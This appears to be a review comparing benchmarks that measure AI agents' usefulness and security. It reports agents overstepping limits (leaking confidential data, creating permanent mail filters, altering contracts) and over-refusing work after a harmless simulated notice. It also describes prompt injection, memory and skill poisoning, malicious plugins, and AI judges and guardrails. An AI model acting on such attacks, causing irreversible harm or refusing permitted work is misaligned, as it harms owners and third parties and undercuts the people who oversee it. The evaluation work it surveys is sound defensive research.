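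A benchmark can enter the registry before anyone has shown that it runs there. It must install correctly, implement the required methods and pass a review by a language model. The registry's software also tries to run a debug task, but a failure doesn't block entry, because most benchmarks need more computing resources than this check provides.

Platforms have been slow to adopt CUBE too. The documentation for NVIDIA's July release of NeMo Gym named Harbor and OpenEnv among compatible libraries, but not CUBE. The list gives only examples, so a CUBE connector may exist. The package page for the AI Alliance's *Common Unified Benchmark Environments* describes CUBE as alpha software whose interfaces may change. The project may have grown since the summer, but it would have had to grow very quickly to reach critical mass by the end of December.

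### Running the same attack on several agents

Li and colleagues applied the idea of a common interface to security. In AutoRedClaw, each test case uses common names for the agent's files and tools, and a small adapter for each harness translates them. For example, OpenClaw keeps its memory file at the top level of its workspace, while another agent, Nanobot, keeps it in a subfolder, so the test case contains a placeholder that the adapter replaces with the right location. The adapters also translate the common name `file.read` to `read` for OpenClaw and `read_file` for Nanobot. A developer can add a harness by writing one file of code.

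These adapters let Li and colleagues run the same attacks on seven harnesses. Most of the harnesses were vulnerable to more than half of the attacks with at least one model. Of the 28 combinations of four models and seven harnesses, 21 ran. Claude Code and Codex each ran with only one model because Li and colleagues used only the model providers that these harnesses support natively. NemoClaw, a security-oriented harness, couldn't run with Gemini because one of its network protections blocked the connection.

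The common names may hide differences that matter for security. Every test case uses `memory.write` for an update to the agent's memory, but the update may be an ordinary file edit in one harness and a dedicated command in another. A developer can probably guard a dedicated command more easily than every possible file edit, so the same test case could face a defence in one harness that the other lacks.

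The selection of cases also makes the harnesses harder to compare. Li and colleagues kept a case only if its attack worked in a trial run on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the collection favours attacks that work on OpenClaw. Another harness might score better partly because the attacks were not selected for working on it.

### What security tests need from an interface

The CUBE paper doesn't discuss attackers, so the following points come from analyzing the methods and options that CUBE and its rivals offer.

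CUBE has methods for the agent and the test runner, but none for an attacker. Simple attacks don't need any. A benchmark's author can put a hostile email in the inbox before the run starts, as AgentDojo does, and the agent will find it like any other email. An adaptive attacker, however, has to revise the email after each attempt, and CUBE has no standard way to insert the new version. If each author invented their own way, every attack program would need a separate connector for every benchmark, which is the problem CUBE is supposed to solve. CUBE allows several agents to share a task, so one of them could play the attacker, but the OSWorld and Terminal-Bench 2 entries both list this feature as unavailable.

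Some attacks should arrive partway through a task, and a faulty connector that doesn't deliver them could make agents look safer than they are. When the GAIA2 events failed to occur in Harbor, every agent failed, and the reviewers noticed. But if a hostile email failed to arrive, the attack success rate would be zero, as if every agent had resisted it. CUBE's debug agent wouldn't reveal the fault, because it only shows that the owner's task is solvable.

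A security benchmark therefore also needs a scripted victim that reads the hostile email and does what it asks. If the grader then reported no attack, testers would know something was wrong. Li and colleagues already make similar checks, confirming that the agent will come across the attacker's text during its task, that the attacker's goal isn't already met at the start, and that the attack works on at least one agent.

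The interface also has to report harm separately from task success. Suppose the agent files the lease correctly but also sends a copy to a stranger. AgentDojo scores these two outcomes separately, but `cube/evaluate` returns a single reward. A benchmark's author could describe the harm in a free-form information field, but other people's software wouldn't check for it there. The registry has an option for multi-dimensional rewards, though neither OSWorld nor Terminal-Bench 2 uses it. An attack result could go there if benchmark authors agreed on its name and meaning.

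The grader can only report harm that appears in the material it checks. In AgentCompass, a benchmark can grade the agent's work in the workspace where the agent did it or in a clean copy. A clean copy is useful for testing a piece of code, but it wouldn't show that the agent had also deleted an unrelated file. A2E can apply new measures to stored records of old runs, and its measures include safety and resistance to prompt injection. But the owner learns little from a measure of resistance if the benchmark contained no attacks.

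Persistent state is harder to accommodate, because capability benchmarks are designed to remove it between tasks. CUBE's stress tests check that resets work and that tasks don't affect each other, whereas a poisoned memory causes harm in a later task. If the memory is in the benchmark's environment, a reset erases it. If it is in the agent's harness, `cube/reset` may leave it in place, and it could then distort the results of unrelated tasks without any grader checking for it.

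Li and colleagues get around this by using separate cases, each in its own container, to test whether an instruction can be planted and whether a planted instruction later affects the agent. This is practical, but no single case covers the whole attack, from the original email through the poisoned memory to the eventual harm. Multiplying the two success rates wouldn't give the probability that a complete attack succeeds, because the rates come from different cases.

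To test the complete attack, a benchmark could have the agent file this year's lease in one session and next year's in another, and reset everything only at the end. The test runner would need a standard command that starts a new session but keeps the agent's memory, and another that saves a copy of the memory for the grader and then clears it. AutoRedClaw's adapters already record where each harness stores its memory, which is part of what these commands would need.

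## Can one set of tasks test both usefulness and safety?

One set of tasks can test both usefulness and safety if each task gives the agent useful work and an opportunity to cause harm while doing it. Many benchmarks that report results for both instead test usefulness on some tasks and safety on others, so an agent can appear safe on tasks it was unable to start.

Designers have arranged the two tests in three ways. With the lease errand, they would look like this:

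- Separate tasks: one task tests whether the agent can file the lease. Another task in the same mailbox tests safety, for instance by having the agent forward a report that contains confidential figures.
- Added attacks: the agent files the lease once with ordinary mail in the inbox, and once with a hostile email among it. AgentDojo works this way.
- Built-in rules: nobody attacks, but the agent fails the task if it breaks a safety rule along the way, such as by overwriting the only signed copy. ShellBench's pass rule is an example.

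### Separate tasks in ClawsBench

*ClawsBench*, from April 2026, tests agents in simulated copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. The agent sends each copy the same requests it would send the real service. To check the copies, the designers recorded 169 exchanges with the real services and compared the replies field by field. They found and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug. The most common was returning a complete record after a change, when the real service returns only a few fields. The copies still don't simulate delays, limits on the number of requests, or other people working in the same files.

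Each task starts from a saved state of the databases behind the services. When the agent stops, a program compares the databases with that saved state and scores the changes, not the agent's own account of what it did.

Twenty tasks test performance and 24 test safety. A performance run scores from 0 to 1, and a safety run from −1 to 1. In a safety run, the agent gets 0 for doing nothing and up to 1 for finishing the job without breaking a rule. It scores below 0 if it does harm it can't undo, such as sending confidential figures to an outsider. Leaving work undone lowers the score but can't make it negative.

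ClawsBench turns these scores into three rates:

- The task success rate is the share of performance runs that score at least 0.8.
- The unsafe action rate is the share of safety runs that score below 0.
- The safe completion rate is the share of safety runs that score at least 0.8.

Safe completion is the only one of the three that measures usefulness and safety on the same run.

The designers tested six models in four harnesses (OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI). They also switched two aids on and off: a set of skills for using the services, and a guiding prompt with five rules about safety and five about getting the work done. They ran every task five times in each of 33 combinations of model, harness and aids, which left 7,224 runs after 36 were lost to technical faults.

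All six models ran in OpenClaw, so those results are the easiest to compare. The table below shows them with both aids on. The last column is 100% minus the percentages of unsafe and safely completed runs.

| Model in OpenClaw | Task success | Unsafe action | Safe completion | Neither unsafe nor safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% | 29% |
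| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% | 51% |

With both aids off, the same agents completed almost no tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on task success, unsafe actions and safe completion. GPT-5.4 had 1% task success and 0% on the other two, and no model exceeded 8% task success or 4% unsafe actions. Between 39% and 65% of these runs ended within three steps. Opus avoided unsafe actions only because it couldn't do the tasks, which is clear from its safe completion rate but not from its unsafe action rate alone.

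GPT-5.4 has a subtler version of the same problem. It has the lowest unsafe action rate of the six with the aids on, but more than half of its safety runs ended with neither harm nor a finished task. Some of these were probably refusals. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 stopped work on 39 runs across 21 tasks after a simulated service displayed a notice that authentication was disabled. The notice was part of the simulation, so refusing didn't protect anyone. In Codex, the same model continued past the same notice and reached 59% task success and 50% safe completion, with a 10% unsafe action rate.

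Over-refusal may not explain all of GPT-5.4's advantage. Among safety runs that ended in either harm or safe completion, 15% of GPT-5.4's were unsafe (7 out of every 48), compared with 32% of Opus's (23 out of every 73). But this comparison is fair only if GPT-5.4's unfinished runs would have gone the same way as its finished ones, and the unfinished runs may have been the harder cases.

The safety tasks also mix attacks with accidents. In one task, someone has planted instructions in a document's comments, and Opus never followed them in any harness. But some of its harmful behaviour involved no attacker. When asked for a one-time mailbox clean-up, for example, it created more than 23 permanent mail filters. An owner who mainly feared prompt injection would therefore learn little from Opus's 23% unsafe action rate.

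It is useful to test attacks and accidents in one benchmark because a defence against one can cause the other. The guiding prompt warns agents to ignore instructions found in documents. Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, read a legal note that prohibited changes to some contracts until the client had been told. It mistook the note for an injected instruction, ignored it and changed all five contracts. A benchmark with only injection tasks would have rewarded the same suspicion.

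The results are also imprecise, because each performance task accounts for 5 percentage points of task success. The 95% interval for Opus's task success runs from 42% to 82%. For unsafe actions, the intervals are 8% to 40% for Opus and 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4. None of the differences between the top five models remained statistically significant after the designers corrected for multiple comparisons.

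Another difficulty is that the performance and safety tasks use different mixes of apps. ClawsBench has one performance task and seven safety tasks that use only Gmail, but three performance tasks and no safety tasks that use only Calendar. An agent that handles calendars well and email badly could therefore get a good task success rate and a poor safety record. ClawsBench found no consistent relationship between task success and unsafe actions, but this is hard to interpret because the two rates come from different tasks. Safe completion avoids this problem, but only for the 24 safety tasks.

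The test also favored the aids. The designers wrote the guiding prompt after studying 1,200 pilot runs on 40 of the benchmark's tasks, so its rules target the mistakes that these tasks provoke. Together, the two aids raised task success in OpenClaw by 39 to 63 percentage points, which the designers warn is an upper bound on the gain to expect on new tasks. The unsafe action rates may also be lower than they would be on new tasks. But the safety tasks are designed to tempt agents into harm, so everyday work might produce fewer unsafe actions.

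### Attacks added to ordinary tasks

Researchers can measure usefulness and security on the same tasks by adding attacks to an existing capability benchmark. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) provides software for this. It uses another benchmark's tasks and wraps that benchmark's environment to change what the agent sees, so that a web page, a database or the user's messages can carry an attack. The tester chooses which part of the environment the attacker controls, which attack to use and what counts as success for the attacker. The original task and its grader stay the same.

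Boisvert and colleagues connected DoomArena to τ-bench and to BrowserGym, a collection of web benchmarks. DoomArena's wrapper intercepts the commands that reset an environment or carry out an action. CUBE has similar commands, so a wrapper like this could probably add the attacks that CUBE has no methods for.

Boisvert and colleagues ran an experiment on 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks, such as exchanging a product or updating an order. The attacker controlled the product catalogue and wanted the customer's personal details, such as a name and postcode. They report how often the agent finished the job, how often the attacker got the data, and how often both happened in the same run, which they call the stealth rate. From these three figures we can work out how often each of the four possible outcomes occurred, with the agent finishing or not and the attacker succeeding or not. They repeated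 the experiment with a judge, a separate GPT-4o model that watched for attacks and stopped the task when it detected one.

| Outcome under attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job done, no data stolen | 24% | 26% | 30% | 23% |
| Job done, data stolen | 15% | 4% | 18% | 5% |
| Job not done, data stolen | 20% | 5% | 21% | 7% |
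| Job not done, no data stolen | 41% | 66% | 31% | 66% |

(Some columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

The runs where the agent finished the job but data was stolen may be the most worrying for an owner, who would have no obvious reason to suspect anything. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, data was stolen in more than a third of the runs that finished the job.

The experiment also shows why it matters to measure usefulness during the attack. The judge reduced data theft from 39% to 11%, but the share of jobs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished under attack without losing data also fell, from 30% to 23%, presumably because the judge stopped some runs that would have ended well. Tests without attacks would have missed most of this loss, since Sonnet completed 67% of those tasks without the judge and 66% with it. GPT-4o's share of jobs finished under attack without losing data rose slightly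 with the judge.

On the web tasks, the judge was both more effective and more disruptive. In a copy of the discussion site Reddit, the attacker bought advertising banners and hid instructions in them. Without the judge, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 81% of runs, and the agent finished its task in 11%. With the judge, both figures were zero. The attacker could no longer control the agent but could stop it from working by buying an advert. Both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so the results are more useful for understanding the method than for choosing an agent today.

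DoomArena counts a finished task as a success even when the attack also succeeds, but AgentDojo does not. On the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate under attack is therefore 48% by DoomArena's rule but would be about 30% by AgentDojo's, for the same behaviour. Both rules are reasonable, but a reader comparing the two benchmarks needs to know which rule produced each score.

OS-Harm, the 2025 extension of OSWorld, assesses safety and task completion separately on the same runs, according to AIMS's *OS-Harm*, a Stanford record of the benchmark. Only its prompt injection tasks add an attack to an ordinary job. In its misuse tasks, completing the task is the failure, so a completion rate for the whole benchmark would combine good outcomes with bad ones.

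*Just Do It!?* (2025) explains that OS-Harm relies on AI judges because fixed rules can't anticipate everything an agent might do on a desktop. The judges also miss some harmful behavior. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (2026), Setia, Neekhra and Gupta compared two kinds of judge on OS-Harm runs. One read the record of what the agent had done and said, and the other inspected the computer afterwards. Of 61 harmful runs on which both gave a verdict, the first caught 41, the second caught 39, and together they caught 47.

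Some of the harm the inspecting judge missed left no trace on the computer, because the agent had agreed to a hostile instruction without changing anything. The inspecting judge also raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of 86 harmless runs compared with 6 for the other judge. The comparison isn't quite even, since the people who labelled the runs worked from the same kind of record as the other judge. Still, both judges missed the same 14 harmful runs, so a "safe" verdict on a single OS-Harm run is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

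### Safety rules in ordinary tasks

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it, and designers can test for this by making safety part of the grade. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) does this. Its current version has 375 tasks set in GitLab (which hosts software projects), an online shop's administration pages, and SuiteCRM (which manages customer records). The tasks have 3,057 rules, about eight per task. For example, the agent must ask before it deletes a customer's record, and it mustn't invent a bank account to complete an expenses form. A few rules do involve an attacker, such as one that requires the agent to ignore instructions hidden in a customer's job title.

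The main measure is completion under policy. For each task, let C be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let V be the number of rules it breaks. Then:

completion under policy = (number of tasks with C = 1 and V = 0) ÷ (total number of tasks)

A single violation cancels all credit for the task. Doing nothing also earns no credit, so an agent can't score well by being useless, as it can when scored only on its rate of unsafe actions.

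Levy and colleagues tested three web agents, all running on GPT-4o. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. The agents therefore broke a rule in about 38% of the tasks that a capability benchmark would have counted as successes.

The gap between the two rates doesn't measure safety by itself. One of the agents, WebVoyager, had a small gap, with 12.8% completion and 10.3% completion under policy. Levy and colleagues explain that the gap was small because the agent seldom got far enough for the rules to matter.

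Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. Some of this decline is expected, because each extra rule is another one the agent can break. An agent that kept each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, would keep all of five rules in only 59% of runs. The decline still matters to an owner, since a real errand may involve many rules.

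These rates also overstate reliability, because an agent got credit if any of its three attempts succeeded. That is a sensible test of capability, but if an agent sends its owner's lease to a stranger, the owner can't replace that attempt with a better one. When Levy and colleagues required all three attempts to succeed within the rules, the best agent's success rate was 5%.

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) multiplies a run's task score by a safety score in which serious violations count more than minor ones. A run needs to do well on both to get a high score, but a minor violation doesn't reduce its score to zero.

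### Rules that nobody states

The agents in ST-WebAgentBench receive the rules in writing at every step. Owners rarely give their agents such a list, and they expect an agent to know that it shouldn't delete the only signed copy of a lease. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests whether agents respect constraints that the request doesn't mention. It turns 40 OSWorld tasks that its agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete into 45 new ones. The instructions stay the same, but the environment now contains something that the agent could damage by taking a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history. The new version adds entries from other sites, which the agent should leave alone.

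Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in every run but broke at least one safety constraint in 38% of them. The agent could do the original tasks, so a lack of basic ability is unlikely to explain those failures. This makes the result easier to interpret than an unsafe action rate from ClawsBench. However, the choice of tasks depended on what this agent could do, so a weaker agent might fail some of them because it lacks the ability.

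Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then added a guardrail, a second model that had to approve each action. They used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of their candidates at judging single actions. Safe success stayed at 62%, and unsafe completion fell only from 38% to 33%. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had succeeded without it. If the researchers had reported only unsafe completions, the guardrail would have looked like a small improvement with no drawback.

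A benchmark can use the term "safe completion" and still reward inaction. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests ordinary requests with hidden risks, defines safe completion as achieving the user's goal without any unsafe action. But its headline measure is the share of tasks on which the agent takes no unsafe action in any of five attempts. This is much stricter than counting the best of three, but an agent can pass by either completing the task or deferring to the user, so one that always deferred would get a perfect score. An owner would also need to know how many tasks the agent finished.

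### Did the agent reach the danger?

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) records whether each run reached the risky part of the task, so that inability isn't mistaken for safety. The tasks run in the agent harness OpenHands, with real tools and local copies of workplace websites. AI models play colleagues and customers, some of whom try to manipulate the agent. Some users are also malicious, so the agent should sometimes refuse.

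A program checks the final state of the environment for harm, and an AI judge, GPT-4.1, reads the record of the run. The judge labels a run a failure if the agent never reached the point where it could have done harm. For example, an agent that can't download a confidential file never has to decide whether to share it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues exclude these failures when they calculate the rate of unsafe behaviour. The table gives the judge's results for four of their seven models, and the column for all tasks is calculated from the two columns before it.

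| Model | Never reached the risk | Unsafe, among runs that reached it | Unsafe, among all tasks | Successful completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 49% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 35% | 53% | 34% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 63% | 32% | 21% |
| o3-mini | 43% | 73% | 41% | 17% |

DeepSeek-R1 behaved unsafely in a slightly smaller share of all tasks than GPT-5, but its unsafe rate was about 10 percentage points higher among the runs that reached the risk. Much of its apparent safety came from getting stuck before it reached the risk. If developers improved only its ability to navigate websites, its unsafe rate across all tasks would probably rise.

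This correction depends on the judge's accuracy. Human experts checked 100 of GPT-4o's runs and classed about 21% of them as failures, while the GPT-4.1 judge classed 42% as failures, often because it mistook a temporary error message for a failed task. The experts found unsafe behaviour in 72% of the runs, but the judge found it in only 36%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat their rates of unsafe behaviour as lower bounds.

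The judge's figures are also inconsistent with each other. For GPT-5, failures and unsafe runs make up about 69% of all tasks, which leaves 31%, yet the judge rated 40% as successfully completed. It must have counted some runs as successful and also as either unsafe or failed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge such inconsistencies and recommend combining AI judges with programmed checks.

The overall rates also average over large differences between kinds of task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved unsafely in 51% of the runs that reached a risk. The rate was 30% when the user had bad intentions, but 86% when the user meant well and no one else was involved. The model had apparently learned to refuse harmful requests but not to take care with innocent ones. The owner of a personal agent is unlikely to make harmful requests, so the 86% rate is more relevant to them.

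### What a single run can show

Suppose the inbox in the lease errand contains a hostile email from someone who wants a copy of the lease. One agent files the lease but also sends that person a copy. Another gets stuck before it opens any mail. A third files the lease, replies to Mrs Okafor and does nothing else. The benchmarks' scoring rules would give these invented runs roughly the following results.

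| Benchmark | Files the lease and sends the copy | Gets stuck before opening the mail | Files the lease and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawsBench, as a safety task | Score below 0 | Score of about 0 | Score of up to 1 |
| DoomArena | Task success and attack success | Neither | Task success only |
| OS-Harm | Completed, unsafe | Not completed, safe | Completed, safe |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Completed, but not under policy | Not completed | Completed under policy |
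| OpenAgentSafety | Unsafe | Failure, left out of the unsafe rate | Safe |

In ClawsBench, the first agent's result would depend on how the designers had classified the errand. If they had classified it as a performance task, the agent could get full marks, because the grader would only need to check the filing and the reply. The agent would get a negative score if the errand were a safety task, and the owner couldn't tell from that score whether the lease was in the right folder.

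When researchers add an attack to an ordinary task, they can see in the same run whether the agent completes the task and whether it resists the attack. But they usually check only for the harm the attacker wanted. An agent could ignore a hostile email, file a lease correctly and delete an unrelated document, and still pass both checks. A built-in rule would catch the deletion if someone had thought to write one, but it wouldn't show how the agent copes with a person actively looking for a weakness.

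A run in which the agent doesn't follow the attack is the hardest to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the attack, ignored it by luck or never read it. Across the 7,224 runs in ClawsBench, an agent explicitly identified a prompt injection only once. ClawsBench attributes the rest of the resistance to agents not reaching the hostile text, although an agent could also read the text and ignore it without comment. Benchmarks could separate these cases better by recording whether the agent opened the email containing the attack. Boisvert and colleagues did something similar when they combined two attacks on τ-bench and counted only the runs in which both were triggered.

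## Do the benchmarks mean the same thing by an attack?

They don't. Security benchmarks for personal agents assume different attackers, let attacks reach the agent by different routes, and disagree about when an attack has succeeded. The same model can therefore look almost immune on one benchmark and very vulnerable on another. In October 2026, Li and colleagues compared three existing benchmarks with RedClaw-Bench, the collection of 330 cases that they built with AutoRedClaw, and found these attack success rates:

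| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1% or less | 1% or less |
| AgentDyn | 1% or less | 1% or less |
| DTap | 40.0% | 25.2% |
| RedClaw-Bench, poisoning cases | 64.7% | 62.0% |

The last row covers the 150 cases where the attacker tries to put something harmful into the agent's persistent state. Li and colleagues conclude that AgentDojo and AgentDyn are out of date for today's agents, and that RedClaw-Bench gives a stronger signal than the other three. The first conclusion seems right, at least for the standard attacks, since a test that both models pass almost perfectly can't be used to tell them apart. The second is harder to judge because the rows differ in so many other ways.

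### What changes from row to row

The attacks vary in quality. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as *AutoRedClaw*, pairs 60 user tasks with 28 attacker goals to make 560 cases. By default, every case uses the same general-purpose attack wording, taken from AgentDojo. Model developers have had access to that wording since 2024, so an attack success rate of 1% or less shows that the models resist one familiar attack, but is weak evidence about how they would handle new ones.

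AgentDyn also has a different purpose, which is mainly to test whether defences leave an agent able to work. A benchmark can be useful for that even if its attacks rarely succeed. Each task includes at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first, so an agent that ignores all third-party instructions will fail. Two filters that had done well on earlier benchmarks failed to distinguish the helpful instructions from the hostile ones, and with GPT-4o they reduced task success to nearly zero.

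Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put more work into the attacks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. An attacking agent revised each attack against a stand-in victim until it worked, and people then reviewed the results. For RedClaw-Bench, a language model wrote an attack tailored to each scenario, using only information that an outsider could plausibly have.

RedClaw-Bench's poisoning attacks also count as successful at an earlier stage than AgentDojo's attacks. An AgentDojo attacker has to achieve the final goal, such as receiving the user's money. A poisoning attack succeeds as soon as the hostile text appears in one of the agent's files or the agent installs the hostile skill. If a planted email got the lease agent to save a line about where to send future leases, RedClaw-Bench would count that as a success even though the agent had not sent any leases there.

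Some of these successes would probably never lead to harm. With GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, attackers got their text into the agent's persona file in 77% of the relevant cases. In the separate trigger cases, which start with the hostile text already in that file, the text caused the harmful action only 20% of the time. For the file of operating rules, the rates were 70% and 60%. A hostile line in the rules file is therefore more likely to cause harm than one in the persona file, but the poisoning rate counts them equally.

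RedClaw-Bench has 30 further cases that are much closer to AgentDojo's. The attacker plants instructions in an email, file or web page and tries to cause a harmful action in the same session, without going through persistent state. Li and colleagues report that these attacks succeeded in 7 of 30 cases (23%) against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 5 of 30 (17%) against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Both rates are far above 1%, so the attacks or their setting do seem harder to resist. But the same two coding agents had rates of 65% and 27% on the poisoning cases they ran. For Codex, much of the gap with AgentDojo appears only when the attacker's aim changes from causing harm to planting text or a skill.

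The harness may also differ between rows. The RedClaw-Bench figures in the comparison match those for OpenClaw, but Li and colleagues don't name the harness behind the other three rows. Their figure for Sonnet 4.5 on DTap is 25.2%, the same rate that the DTap paper gives for Claude Code. If they are the same result, the comparison sets Claude Code on one benchmark against OpenClaw on the other. Using Claude Code for both would nearly eliminate the apparent jump from 25.2% to 62.0%, because Sonnet 4.5's rate on RedClaw-Bench's poisoning cases was 26.7% in that harness. This is an inference from matching numbers, and Claude Code was tested on only 60 of the 150 poisoning cases, so it doesn't prove that the two benchmarks are equally hard.

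Finally, the benchmarks select cases differently. RedClaw-Bench includes only attacks that had already worked on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it will produce higher attack success rates than a benchmark that also includes failed attacks. After 1,500 attempts at generating cases, about 20% of the poisoning candidates and 46% of the trigger candidates had qualified. The 20% isn't the true success rate, because some of the rejected candidates were faulty.

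The selection was also noisy. When DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw ran the finished benchmark, the poisoning attacks succeeded in only 81% of cases, though each had presumably succeeded against the same combination before. DTap's designers also tuned their attacks on a stand-in agent, so selection probably explains more of RedClaw-Bench's lead over AgentDojo than of its lead over DTap.

### Who the attacker is

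Other benchmarks for the same kind of agent differ even more in what they let an attacker do. The designers of SafeClawArena, which *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* introduced, began with principles of ordinary computer security and looked for places where personal agents break them. For example, operating systems try to give each program only the access it needs, but a skill gets all of the agent's access as soon as it loads. This approach produced 406 tasks in four groups:

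- In attacks on the skill supply chain, the owner's agent loads a hostile skill or plugin.
- In attacks on persistent state, someone tampers with the agent's memory or configuration files.
- In attacks on data flow, credentials leave the agent through a channel that should have blocked them.
- In indirect prompt injection, a document that the agent reads contains hostile instructions.

Only the last group matches AgentDojo's definition of an attack. The first includes attacks that work without influencing the model. A plugin is code that runs inside the agent's own software with the same privileges. Malicious plugins succeeded in 100% of tests on every platform without added protections, whichever model was in use, so a safer model wouldn't have helped. Such attackers are realistic, since researchers have found more than 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace.

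In CIK-Bench, published by Wang and colleagues in April 2026, the attacker can use the owner's channel. The benchmark is named after the three kinds of persistent state it poisons: capability (skills), identity and knowledge (memory). Its attacker has more access than RedClaw-Bench's, but its attacks also have to go further, because after the attacker poisons one kind of state, a later message, nearly always in a new session, has to set off the harmful action. Each model faced 76 such attacks and 12 baseline requests with nothing poisoned, and the team ran the whole set five times.

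CIK-Bench measures both the complete attack and its separate stages, so readers can check how well one predicts the other. With GPT-5.4, 96% of attempts to poison the identity files succeeded. When the researchers inserted the poison themselves, the harmful action followed in 76% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 73%, but complete attacks succeeded in 63% of cases. The hostile text that an agent saves may be weaker than the version the researchers insert, though part of the gap could be chance.

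*From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) presents PASB (Personalized Agent Security Bench), which also tests a deployed OpenClaw. Its attacks come through the user's messages, outside content, tool output and long-term memory. The attacker can't see inside the agent but can watch its replies and tool calls. In the tests of whether an attacker can alter the agent's memory, the attack arrives in the user's message, as in CIK-Bench. In the main injection test, it arrives in a tool's output while the user is asking for something harmless. PASB therefore has two different attackers, only one of whom has access to the owner's channel. It ran on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini, which were old models even then, so its rates are a poor guide to current agents.

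*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes the broadest view of what counts as an attack. It tests OpenClaw and five commercial products based on it, using 205 cases written for the study. Their 13 categories are adapted from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do in computer networks, and range from reconnaissance to stealing data and disrupting a business. The cases mostly read as harmful instructions to the agent, so the attacker seems to be the person giving the instructions. Overall attack success ranged from 16% for MaxClaw to 55% for QClaw.

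Many of these successes would look innocent in another setting. An owner whose internet connection has failed might well ask an agent to list the computer's network connections, which here counts as "discovery". For OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini, the rates for each category imply that reconnaissance and discovery account for 26 of the 40 successful attacks. None of its successes involved sending stolen data out, whereas QClaw carried out 80% of the data-theft cases. The overall rates, 19% for OpenClaw and 55% for QClaw, rank the two sensibly but don't show this difference in data theft, which matters most to an owner.

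The table compares all of these tests, including the June 2026 *SafeClawBench*, whose success rules are discussed below. RedClaw-Bench has three rows because its attackers have different goals.

| Benchmark | Attacker | Entry point | Duration | An attack succeeds when… |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Outsider | Content returned by tools | One task | The attacker's goal is met in the environment |
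| AgentDyn | Outsider | Content returned by tools | One longer task | The attacker's goal is met in the environment |
| DTap | Outsider, or the user | Requests, tools, skills, environment content, or a mixture | One task, often with linked steps | A check of the environment finds the harm |
| RedClaw-Bench, same-session cases | Outsider | Emails, files, web pages | One session | The harmful action occurs |
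| RedClaw-Bench, poisoning cases | Outsider | Emails, files, web pages, skill packages | Ends when the poison is in place | Hostile text is saved or a hostile skill installed |
| RedClaw-Bench, trigger cases | Outsider whose poison is already in place | Persistent state | One later task | The harmful action occurs |
| SafeClawArena | Outsider or supplier of a skill or plugin | Skills, plugins, saved state, documents | Varies, and can involve saved state | A planted secret reaches a forbidden channel |
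| PASB | Outsider, or someone using the owner's channel | Messages, web content, tool output, memory | Several steps or sessions | Main test: the agent calls the skill the attacker chose |
| CIK-Bench | Someone using the owner's channel | Messages and installed skills | Usually two sessions | The agent does the harm without asking first |
| OpenClaw variants test | Apparently the person giving instructions | The request itself | One interaction per case | The agent carries out the instruction |
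| SafeClawBench | Outsider or user | Messages, documents, tool output, memory | One reply or one sandbox run | Three separate rules apply |

Three of these benchmarks ran GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, so comparing their results keeps the model and harness roughly the same, although OpenClaw probably changed between April and October.

| Test of GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| CIK-Bench, nothing poisoned | 25% |
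| RedClaw-Bench, trigger cases | 45% |
| CIK-Bench, skills poisoned | 58% |
| CIK-Bench, identity files poisoned | 63% |
| RedClaw-Bench, poisoning cases | 65% |
| SafeClawArena | 70% |
| CIK-Bench, memory poisoned | 81% |

Published figures for how often this agent falls for attacks range from 25% to 81%. The benchmarks also disagree on which model is safer. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5 on RedClaw-Bench's poisoning cases, but Sonnet did much worse on the trigger cases, with a rate of 69%. Sonnet also did worse in all four conditions of CIK-Bench.

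### When an attack has succeeded

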